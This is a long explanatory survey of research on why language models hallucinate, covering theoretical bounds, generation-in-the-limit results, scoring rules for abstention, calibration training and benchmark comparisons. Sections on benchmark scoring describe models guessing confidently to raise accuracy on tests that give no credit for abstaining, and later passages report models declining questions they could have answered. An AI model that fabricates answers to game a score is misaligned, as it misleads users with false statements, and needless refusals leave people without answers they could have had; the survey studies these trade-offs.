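Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models from two families to propose chemical formulas with required properties and changes to DNA sequences. They controlled the singleton rate of the training data and counted a discovery when a model exactly reproduced a result from after its knowledge cutoff. Higher singleton rates consistently led to more discoveries. An engineer who filters out rare facts to reduce hallucination may therefore also lose some of a research model's useful suggestions.

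The singleton bound doesn't explain invented references (see the first section). The more general inequality might, because a judge can fail for reasons other than missing facts.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, an older kind of language model that chooses each word based only on the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same words beginning with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two prompts are equally common and these are the only possible endings, the model is wrong at least half the time, even if both sentences appear in its training data thousands of times.

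Modern models can use much more context, but their memory is still limited. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that has to remember which claims are facts when the facts follow no pattern and are rare among plausible claims. They prove that the most efficient use of limited memory gives high confidence to some falsehoods, even when the training data is perfect and includes every fact. Their setting is idealised, but the result may explain invented references. More mentions of each title might not help if the model lacks the memory to distinguish all the titles.

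### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data whose singleton rate they could control. They drew training sets of 10,000 film records from IMDb, repeating some records more than others to vary the singleton rate. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, in that order. They then trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Such a model picks the year from the genre alone, so it can easily give one comedy the year of another.

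The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%. The direction was as predicted, but using the singleton rate as a forecast would have overestimated the errors by a factor of two. This is consistent with the 2024 bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns considered fitting an exact formula but found the coefficients varied too much between models and datasets.

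They also fine-tuned four small transformer models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 synthetic biographies. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again tended to hallucinate less when the rate was lower.

Next they made the models less calibrated on purpose. During the last third of the smallest T5 model's training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each, on data with a singleton rate of about 28%. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The model assigned too much probability to biographies it had already seen, so it produced fewer new, false ones. Its accuracy when prompted for a particular fact stayed about the same, whereas with ordinary training it would have kept improving slowly.

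In both GPT-2 models, repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination by 8–10%, but repeating them late increased it. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and that too much repetition could make it worse at applying general rules. Since their models are tiny by current standards and their biographies all have the same few attributes, a developer would need to repeat the experiment before relying on the technique in a large model.

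### Questions that past data don't settle

All these bounds assume that future questions come from the same source as the training data. Bowen Xu (2025), who was not involved in the diagonal proofs, rejects that assumption for any system meant to cope with the real world in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that gets food at the same time every day and concludes that it always will, but one day the farmer slaughters it. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, and the examples can't show which will hold in the next case.

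Bowen Xu objects to the diagonal proofs because they count every error as a hallucination. A model that names Chang'an, a former capital, as China's capital has outdated knowledge, which he doesn't count as hallucination. He reserves the word for two kinds of error. In false memorization, the model's output contradicts something in its training data, and developers can in principle correct this because the data are finite. In false generalization, the model generalizes incorrectly from past examples to a new case, which he considers inevitable.

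He also argues that real models handle only texts of limited length, so the number of possible inputs is finite and a large enough training set could contain them all. That is true in theory, but nobody could collect such a training set, as the previous section showed.

The open-world argument is a good reason not to promise that a model will never make a mistake on new kinds of questions. But it gives no error rate, and it applies to people as much as to machines. It also holds only if the model has to answer. Bowen Xu agrees that a model can avoid many errors by saying "I don't know", but he objects that nobody wants a machine that can only repeat what it has memorized. A model given that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x*, for example, should be able to work out 1 × 2.

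This example doesn't count against declining to answer questions about strangers' birthdays. The machine can work out 1 × 2 from rules it already has, but no rule gives a stranger's date of birth. A system could answer the first kind of question and decline the second, provided it can tell them apart.

He makes a similar objection to training a second model to detect hallucinations, because the detector will also misjudge some new cases. A detector that learns only from examples therefore can't be perfect, but he accepts that an imperfect one can still remove some errors.

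The singleton bound is hard to apply in practice because users may ask about different things from those the training text mentions. Kalai and colleagues expect this mismatch to raise error rates, but it could also lower them. In the example with 1,000 people, users who ask only about the 800 birthdays the model has learned will never get a wrong date. If they ask only about the other 200, and the model always guesses, they will get a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

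## Checking which goals a theorem sets against each other

People usually want more from a model than a low error rate. They may also want a wide range of ideas, or a direct answer to a vague question. Some theorems show that a system can't meet several such goals at once, as the CAP theorem does for consistency, availability and partition tolerance.

One way to test an impossibility theorem is to drop each goal in turn and look for a system that meets the others. The 1985 consensus theorem passes this test because a protocol can easily provide any two of agreement, validity and termination. If the remaining goals still can't all be met, the dropped goal isn't part of the conflict, and a designer would gain nothing by giving it up. Sometimes two goals contradict each other by definition, in which case there is no trade-off to discover.

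### Valid output and full coverage

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe a game between a program and an opponent. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences. The program has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The opponent secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the program must produce a new string from the same language, and it gets no feedback on whether it was right. It succeeds, or "generates in the limit", if every string it produces from some point on is valid.

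Integers can stand in for strings. Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for every integer *a*, the set containing *a* and every integer above it. If the opponent reveals 5, the program can reply with 6, because every candidate that contains 5 also contains 6. The program never makes a mistake if it always replies with a number larger than any it has seen.

Yet the program can't reliably work out which language the opponent picked. Suppose the opponent reveals 5, 6, 7 and so on. If the program never guesses "5 and everything above it", the opponent carries on forever, and the program never gives the right answer. If the program does guess it, the opponent reveals 4 and continues upwards until the program guesses "4 and everything above it", then reveals 3, and so on. If this continues forever, the opponent reveals every integer, and the program guesses wrong infinitely often.

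Mark Gold proved in 1967 that naming the language is impossible in general, even for some simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan later proved that generating valid strings is possible for every list of candidate languages.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program goes down the list looking for "critical" candidates, which fit all the examples and lie entirely inside every earlier candidate that fits. Generating from the first candidate that fits can fail, because that candidate may contain the true language plus some extra strings, and then no example will ever rule it out. Each critical candidate lies inside the critical ones before it, and from some point on, the true language is always among them. The program checks more of the list at each step and generates from the last critical candidate it has found. Eventually that candidate is always either the true language or a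 part of it, so everything the program generates is valid.

The guarantee doesn't limit how long the program can take to stop making mistakes. With an infinite list, the program can never tell whether it has made its last one. With a finite list, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough to end the mistakes, but no fixed number is enough if users can supply prompts that the program has to continue.

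The program may also use a smaller and smaller part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, a fault in which a generative model keeps producing the same few kinds of output. They asked whether any method could avoid it.

For most interesting lists of candidates, the answer is no. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, replace the opponent with random examples and define two goals:

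- Consistency: as the number of examples grows, the probability that the model is able to produce an invalid string (or to repeat an example) falls to zero.
- Breadth: as the number of examples grows, the probability that the model is able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen rises to one.

They prove that no model can have both if naming the language is impossible for that list. The proof assumes that a program can determine which strings the model can produce. Models that write one token at a time meet this condition, even if they can use other software while writing.

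A model with both consistency and breadth would amount to a complete description of the language, so a program could compare it with the candidates and name the right one, which contradicts Gold's result. The game with integers shows this directly. After seeing 5, 6, 7 and so on for long enough, a model with both properties must be unable to produce 4, because the language might start at 5. The opponent then reveals 4, waits until the model can't produce 3, and continues downward. If the language is all the integers, the model keeps excluding valid numbers forever.

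This conflict between consistency and breadth passes the test, because a program can achieve either goal when the other is dropped. The program that always replies with a larger number is consistent but lacks breadth, while a program that can produce any integer achieves breadth by giving up consistency.

But both goals concern what a model can produce, however improbable. An ordinary language model gives every string a nonzero probability, so it has breadth but lacks consistency, even if only one in a trillion of the strings it produces is invalid. Many developers stop a model from choosing the least likely tokens. This reduces breadth and removes some errors, but the theorem doesn't predict how many.

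The designer of a customer service chatbot would give up breadth. Customers might notice the repeated phrases, but few would mind. A narrow range is a serious fault in a program that invents test cases for software, because the missing case may be the one that would have exposed a bug. Its designer would probably accept some invalid test cases to get a wider range, even though users would have to throw them out.

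Asking for slightly less breadth may not remove the conflict. Kalavasis and colleagues show that it remains even if the model may miss any finite number of valid strings, at least for models whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. They also describe later work by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei, whose algorithm eventually produces only valid strings and still covers a non-trivial fraction of the language.

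Examples of invalid strings remove the conflict. In the game with integers, a program given 5 as valid and 4 as invalid can determine exactly where the language starts. Until it receives an invalid number, it can treat all integers as valid. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of human feedback after pretraining, though somebody has to know which outputs are wrong and label them.

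*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* is one of two papers from 2026 that let the model make some errors. It ranks strings by importance and requires a program to cover them in good time, not just eventually. This requirement rules out perfect validity in general, but a program that hallucinates at a low rate can provide a meaningful guarantee of timely coverage.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that the best available combination of error rate and breadth depends on the list of candidates. For every such combination, there is a list that allows it but nothing stricter. The paper does not settle when a program can gain breadth by making more errors. Nobody has a list of candidates for "all true statements in English", so an engineer can't use these results to calculate how much breadth a given error rate would allow.

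### An auction inside the model

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) sets four properties against each other. Karpowicz originally claimed that no language model could have all four when a question requires it to combine different pieces of knowledge, but in the revised version limits the claim to models and questions that meet certain conditions.

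He treats inference, the process by which a model produces an answer, as an auction. The bidders are parts of the network, such as attention heads, which pick out the earlier words that matter for the next one. Each part has some private knowledge and reports it, honestly or not. A rule then chooses the answer and charges or credits each part, and each part tries to maximise the value it places on the answer minus what it pays. The four properties are:

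- Truthfulness: honest reporting is each part's best strategy, whatever the other parts report.
- Information conservation: the payments add up to zero.
- Participation: a part that has relevant knowledge and reports it honestly never ends up with a net loss.
- Optimality: among the answers that the model can derive from its relevant knowledge, the rule chooses the one with the highest total value to the parts, after subtracting a penalty for departing from the truth.

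The proof relies on a theorem that the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont published in the 1970s. Truthfulness and optimality together determine all of each part's payment except an adjustment. This adjustment can depend on what the other parts report but not on the part's own report, because a part that could influence its own adjustment might gain by lying. For the payments to add up to zero, the adjustments must add up to a total that depends on all the reports.

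Suppose two attention heads, A and B, both encode the fact that a drug is dangerous for a certain patient. In a simple version of the model, their adjustments must total 0 if neither head signals the danger and 1 if one or both do. When only A signals it, the total must rise by 1. A's adjustment can't depend on A's own signal, so B's must rise by 1. Likewise, A's must rise by 1 when only B signals the danger. When both do, both adjustments rise and the total is 2 instead of the required 1, so the adjustments can't meet the requirement in every case. If A and B encoded different facts, the required total when both signalled would be 2, and the adjustments would meet it.

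Karpowicz calls knowledge "contested" when it causes this mismatch. Knowledge can be contested in this sense without any disagreement, since the two heads in the example agree and are both right. In his simplest model with more than two parts, the mismatch arises only if all the parts share a fact. It disappears if one of the available answers can express the whole truth.

Dropping participation makes no difference, and Karpowicz acknowledges that the proof never uses it. The other three properties do conflict, and a designer can get any two by giving up the third:

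- Without optimality, the rule can ignore all the reports and always give the same answer, with no payments.
- Without conservation, the payments that Green and Laffont studied provide truthfulness and optimality.
- With a weaker form of truthfulness, in which honesty only has to be the best strategy on average, known payment schemes balance exactly and still choose the best answer.

The obvious goal to give up is conservation, because no chatbot user needs the model's internal payments to add up to zero. Karpowicz intends conservation to guard against fabrication, but in the drug example the payments fail to balance even though the model has fabricated nothing. Truthfulness in his sense also doesn't make the answer true, since part of the network can faithfully report information that is false.

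The auction also probably doesn't describe real networks. Training adjusts all the attention heads together to reduce a single loss, and the heads don't have interests of their own or choose what to report. Karpowicz calls the auction an idealised model and leaves testing it on real systems to future research.

Karpowicz also proves a result about a simplified transformer, without assuming any strategic behaviour. If each part of the model predicted the next word alone, the parts' losses would never balance the loss of the whole model. In his example, a tiny model correctly completes "The quick brown" with "fox", and the imbalance is 5.56. Counting the two attention heads as one part reduces it to 3.73 without changing the model's predictions. Because the imbalance depends on how somebody divides up the network, it can't show whether an answer is false, and Karpowicz warns against using it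 that way.

His opening example is closer to a choice that designers face. A user asks how some diplomatic negotiations ended. The model has information that the two countries were discussing a trade agreement, but not about the outcome, and it could reply with exactly that. Karpowicz accepts that this reply is truthful and uses the available knowledge. His only objection is that users may find it more irritating than a confident invention. A designer who prefers the honest reply gives up some user satisfaction, which isn't one of the four properties.

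### Questions without a single right answer

*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) considers prompts that don't contain enough information to settle the answer. Suppose a committee asks a model which of two students should receive a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, while Student B has an average of 8.7 and severe need. The answer depends on whether grades or need matters more, and the committee hasn't told the model which does.

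Venugopal conjectures that in such cases a model can't always provide all of the following:

- Strong correctness: the answer follows logically from the information in the prompt.
- Strict non-bias: the model doesn't favour one answer over another unless the prompt justifies it or the model states the assumption it is making.
- Decisive utility: the model gives a concrete answer, instead of refusing or only asking for clarification.

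The conflict follows from the definitions alone. Venugopal calls a prompt underdetermined if it is compatible with more than one answer. The scholarship prompt is compatible with choosing A and with choosing B, so neither choice follows from it. Strong correctness requires an answer that follows from the prompt, and decisive utility requires the model to choose A or B. No answer can meet both requirements, whether or not the model is biased.

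The conjecture therefore fails the test of dropping each goal in turn, because giving up non-bias doesn't make a decisive answer strongly correct. Venugopal states that a correct and decisive answer must be biased, but this is true only because no such answers exist. The CAP theorem is different because its definition of consistency doesn't mention availability. The conflict between the two emerges only from an analysis of what information a server can have after the network loses a message.

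Non-bias and decisiveness may not conflict. "Assuming that grades come first, choose A" is a concrete answer that states its assumption, so it meets the definition of strict non-bias. Venugopal's formal argument leaves out the exception for stated assumptions and treats any choice between A and B as biased.

He also treats refusals generously, counting "I cannot determine the best candidate without knowing the selection criterion" as strongly correct. That reply is reasonable, but it is about what the prompt leaves open, and it doesn't follow from the students' grades and needs in the way his definition requires.

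The conjecture is still a useful reminder that some questions need more information rather than a better model. A more capable model can't work out the committee's priorities if nobody has stated them. A model that recommends A hasn't necessarily said anything false about either student, so this isn't a hallucination problem.

Venugopal recommends relaxing all three goals. A model could reply that A should get the scholarship if grades come first and B if need comes first, and ask how much weight to give each. This reply follows from the prompt and favours neither student, but the committee has to do more work before it gets a recommendation. If the committee needs one straight away, the model can choose a student and state the assumption behind the choice.

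A designer could also let the model choose without giving a reason. The committee would get a quick answer and probably notice nothing wrong. But if the model always put grades first and the committee used it for hundreds of decisions, poorer students could keep losing out under a rule that nobody on the committee had chosen.

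## Allowing the system not to answer

The assumption that the model has to answer is usually the easiest to relax. A designer who lets the model abstain accepts fewer answers in exchange for fewer wrong ones. The consensus protocol Paxos is a precedent, since its servers may stall but don't record conflicting decisions.

The database program that avoids the singleton bound can check whether it has a birthday stored, but a language model has only a rough indication of which of its answers are right. Its designer therefore needs a way to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, and a rule for how high that likelihood must be before the model gives the answer.

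### How sure is sure enough

Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses *L* points and abstaining scores 0, a model with probability *p* of being right should answer only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. At a penalty of 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, while one with a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

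An examiner can create the same incentive without deducting points by giving partial credit of *L*/(1 + *L*) for an abstention. If "I don't know" earns 75% of a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

The penalty for an error should depend on how much harm the error does. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

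### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right. Wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, so *L* and the threshold are both zero. A model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers will get one right on average. Compared with abstaining, this raises its accuracy slightly but gives its users about 364 false statements.

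Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy on any test that marks each answer right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining. At least one of the possible answers must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining always scores zero.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses another language model to rate responses out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains hallucinations, so "I don't know" could still score lower than a made-up answer. Developers use test scores to choose training data, designs and finished models, so the incentive to guess carries over to the models people use.

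Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how misleading accuracy can be. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first. But o4-mini also answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most of the rest. With a penalty of 1 per error, o4-mini would score −56 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5. (A program that always abstained would beat both.)

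When Kalai and colleagues told the models that wrong answers would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often, not from greater knowledge.

### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state their scoring rules in each question, which they call an open rubric. In February 2026 they tried this on all of SimpleQA with four models released in 2025: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

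The researchers wanted to know whether a test would encourage developers to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains if they don't.

The following table gives average scores per question. The first two columns of figures are for prompts that didn't mention scoring. The last two are for prompts that described how errors and abstentions would be scored, with an incentive equivalent to a penalty of 1.

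| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 1 with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Measured by accuracy, the check made every model look worse. Once the question stated the penalty, the check improved every score.

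The accuracy figures don't show how many errors the check prevented. Kalai and colleagues also scored the answers from the first setting with a penalty of 1 per error, though the prompt hadn't mentioned a penalty. Accuracy minus this score gives the share of wrong answers. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% of all questions to 9%, while its right answers fell by ten percentage points. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, and its right answers fell by seven points. By this arithmetic, the check was worth using for all four models whenever an error did more than about half as much harm as a right answer did good.

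The check also raised all four scores when Kalai and colleagues applied the penalty without telling the models about it. A test can therefore reward caution just by penalizing errors. Stating the penalty lets a model adjust to it, and makes it fair to expect guesses when errors carry no penalty. A prompt telling Claude Opus 4.5 to make its best guess was enough to raise its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46.

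The headline result, that the check helps at every penalty including zero, combines two procedures. At zero, where abstaining can't help, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. That raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.73, but the gain isn't evidence for abstaining.

With stated penalties equivalent to 3 and 9, the models abstained more, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although its instructions were to answer only when its chance of being right was above 75%.

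These models were overconfident, but they had some usable information about their own reliability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence predicted whether each of four models would abstain. Altering the models' internal activity to shift their confidence also changed how often they abstained, which suggests that confidence was a cause of abstention. But before the researchers specified any threshold, abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%, so a designer can't assume that a new model will be about as cautious as the old one.

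The confidence the four models stated in words also had an independent influence on whether they abstained, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than a calibrated measure of confidence did.

### Training a model to report its confidence

If the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on whether the answer is right, training encourages guessing just as an accuracy test does.

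*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2026) describes an alternative developed at MIT. The model states a confidence, *q*, with each answer. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and *q*. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

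*p*<sup>2</sup> − (*q* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

The second term disappears when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The first term grows with *p*, so the model still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right.

Not every penalty for false confidence has both properties. With a logarithmic penalty, the model also does best by stating its confidence accurately for any given answer. But an answer with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, has an expected reward of about −0.23. The model could earn zero, which is more, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

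In tests on models with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, the new reward improved calibration by up to 90% without reducing accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The new reward also improved calibration on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. Damani and colleagues got a larger improvement from it than from separate programs trained afterwards to estimate the model's confidence.

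Kalai and Vempala proved that calibrated models must hallucinate, but calibration in a different sense can help reduce hallucination. Their theorem concerns the probabilities with which a model generates text, whereas Damani and colleagues train a model to state how likely its own answer is to be right. A model can do that accurately and still withhold answers that are probably wrong.

Calibrated confidence doesn't prevent errors unless somebody acts on it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence, which makes it perfectly calibrated. Confidence also has to vary with the question. A model that gets 60% of questions right and reports 60% confidence in every answer is calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

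Developers can also reward abstention directly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. If the reward is too large, however, a model could settle into always abstaining before it learns to solve the problems. For example, a model might be right on only 30% of questions early in training. If abstaining earns half as much as a correct answer, the model would score higher by abstaining on everything than by answering everything.

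A company that rents a model from somebody else can't retrain it. *I-CALM* (2026) studies what such a company can do through the prompt alone: ask the model for its confidence, state the payoffs for answering and abstaining, and add instructions about humility and truthfulness.

### Choosing the threshold from data

Conformal methods use test questions to decide when a model should abstain, without changing the model itself. They need a score that tends to be higher for right answers, such as how much several responses agree. Kalai and colleagues cite a version for language models that Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and others published in 2024.

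Suppose a designer wants the system to answer at most 5% of questions wrongly. She collects 999 questions with known answers and records the model's response and score for each. She then finds the lowest cut-off score that leaves at most 49 wrong answers, and has the system abstain when a response scores below it. The chance that the system answers the next question wrongly is then at most 5%.

To see why, we can add the next question to the 999 and consider the lowest cut-off that would leave at most 50 wrong answers among all 1,000. If the order of the questions carries no information, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that the system would answer it wrongly at this cut-off is at most 5%. The designer can't calculate this cut-off without the new question. But her own cut-off leaves at most 49 wrong answers among the first 999, and so at most 50 among all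 1,000, which means it is at least as strict.

The argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. If the confidence score is a poor guide to which answers are right, the cut-off ends up higher and the system abstains more.

The guarantee requires the new question to be interchangeable with the test questions, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. A bank that chose its cut-off using questions about current accounts loses the guarantee when customers start asking about mortgages. An attacker who searches for questions the model gets wrong also breaks the condition.

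Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be weaker than it sounds. The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If the system answers only one question in ten, half of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The 5% is also an average over topics, so the system could do well on common questions and badly on rare ones.

The guarantee also depends on correct marking. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a test may mark a valid answer as wrong because the list of accepted wordings doesn't include it, which would make the cut-off needlessly strict. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as markers sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. That would make the cut-off too lenient.

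### How often current models err and abstain

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company's *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that, at the benchmark's launch, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

A year later the best models do much better, although the company has since removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results from the start of November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Readers can use the published figures to estimate how often each model was right, was wrong or gave no full answer, and how it would score if the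 penalty for wrong answers were different.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partial answer or none | 10% | 37% |
| Score at penalty 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score at penalty 3 | 2 | 45 |
| Score at penalty 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice if the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a right answer, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if the penalty is larger. The last two rows apply the larger penalties to answers the models had already given, and either model might abstain more if the prompt stated those penalties.

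The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%. Fable 5.1's works out at about 69%, even though the model answered only 22% of all questions wrongly.

A model that gets more questions right has fewer left to hallucinate on, so this measure alone doesn't show how many wrong answers a model gave. A blog post, *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), used the measure to argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a rate of 86%, hallucinates three times as much as the smaller Chinese model GLM-5.2, with 28%. Artificial Analysis had measured GPT-5.5's accuracy at 57% in April, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (86% of the remaining 43%). Without GLM-5.2's accuracy, we can't tell how many more wrong answers GPT-5.5 gave.

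A newer model may abstain less often than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) compares Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, with the earlier Mythos 5. On factual questions without access to sources, the new model abstained less and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. A user for whom errors are especially harmful may have been better off with the older model.

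An earlier Anthropic model was far more cautious on a harder test, which covered twelve languages and drew its questions from Wikipedia articles that had existed in only one language. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online version of the company's April 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly and expressed uncertainty instead of answering on 55.2%. At most a third of its responses were right, but it could have given nearly three right answers for every wrong one.

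LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI, too, significantly reduced hallucinations in the model it released in September. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, second to Claude Fable 5.2 for factual knowledge. That ranking used accuracy, so it doesn't show which of the two models gives fewer wrong answers.

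### Is a cautious model any use?

A model can avoid errors by hardly ever answering, but people may then stop using it. This is a sound objection to judging models by hallucination rate alone. As of June 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small can't store many obscure facts, so it presumably achieved this rate by declining to answer most questions.

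Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a model can be cautious without going that far. Its share of right answers was about nine percentage points lower than Fable 5.1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points lower. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on how much an abstention harms the user, which the threshold rule has so far treated as zero.

If abstaining loses *c* points, answering is worthwhile when *p* is above (*L* − *c*)/(1 + *L*). When the penalty for errors is 3, a penalty of 1 for abstaining lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. A driver at a fork has to go one way or the other, so silence from a navigation system may be as bad as a wrong direction. In that case *c* equals *L*, the threshold is zero, and the system should always give its best guess. A pharmacist who can look up a dose in a minute loses little when a chatbot doesn't give it, so the threshold should stay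 high.

Some abstentions are mistakes. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a 50-question test of older models. An instruction to abstain when evidence was missing alone eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering would recover some of those answers but also allow more errors. A better estimate of confidence could recover them without adding errors.

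Abstention also doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong. A model that has learned a popular misconception from its training data may repeat it every time with high confidence, so neither a consistency check nor a confidence threshold would make it abstain.

A model can often do something more useful than abstain, such as leaving out a doubtful detail, asking what the user meant, or offering a guess labeled as one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring, which classes responses as right, wrong or abstaining, doesn't allow for an answer that begins "I would guess". They also warn that some users disregard such labels, and for those users it may be safer to withhold the guess.

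## Allowing outside evidence and repeated attempts

A system that abstains leaves the user without an answer. It can sometimes answer more safely by looking up the facts, having something outside the model check its output, or trying several times and comparing the results. All of these take time and money, and each suits only some tasks.

### Looking things up

Xu and colleagues exempt models that can consult an outside source from their Theorem 3, because such models don't learn about the truth only from training examples. Suppose a passenger asks a chatbot which platform the 9:15 leaves from, ten minutes after station staff moved the train. The chatbot couldn't have learned the new platform in training, but it could look it up on the departure board. This works because people keep the board up to date, so a saved copy of last month's board wouldn't qualify.

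*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* gives a formal version of this exemption, which it calls the oracle escape. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers every question of some kind, even if no program could. The theorem states that there is a truth on which every ordinary model errs, while a model with access to an oracle never does. The proof has two steps:

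1. For each ordinary model, choose an input that asks about the model's own output on that input. Define the oracle's answer so that it contradicts the output. The truth is whatever the oracle answers, so the model is wrong.
2. Give a model access to the oracle and have it repeat the oracle's answer to every question. This model is never wrong.

The second step works only because the proof defines the truth as the oracle's answers. It would still work if the oracle gave the answer that the Sun orbits the Earth. The theorem shows that a model can be as accurate as its source if it copies the source faithfully, but not that any real source is accurate. A real database also couldn't be the oracle in the proof, because no program can compute a truth on which every ordinary model errs.

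The same paper describes an experiment with a less perfect source. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered 1,000 questions about invented scientific facts, such as a fictional element that superconducts at room temperature. It used retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt. With clean documents, its accuracy was about 98.6%. When the researchers corrupted the documents with 15% noise, the system scored 76.5% for robustness. Retraining the model on the facts people asked for most often, while keeping retrieval, raised the robustness score to 92.3%, but accuracy with clean documents fell to about 96.5%. Retraining cost more at first but became cheaper than retrieval alone after about 287 queries.

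### Errors that remain with retrieval

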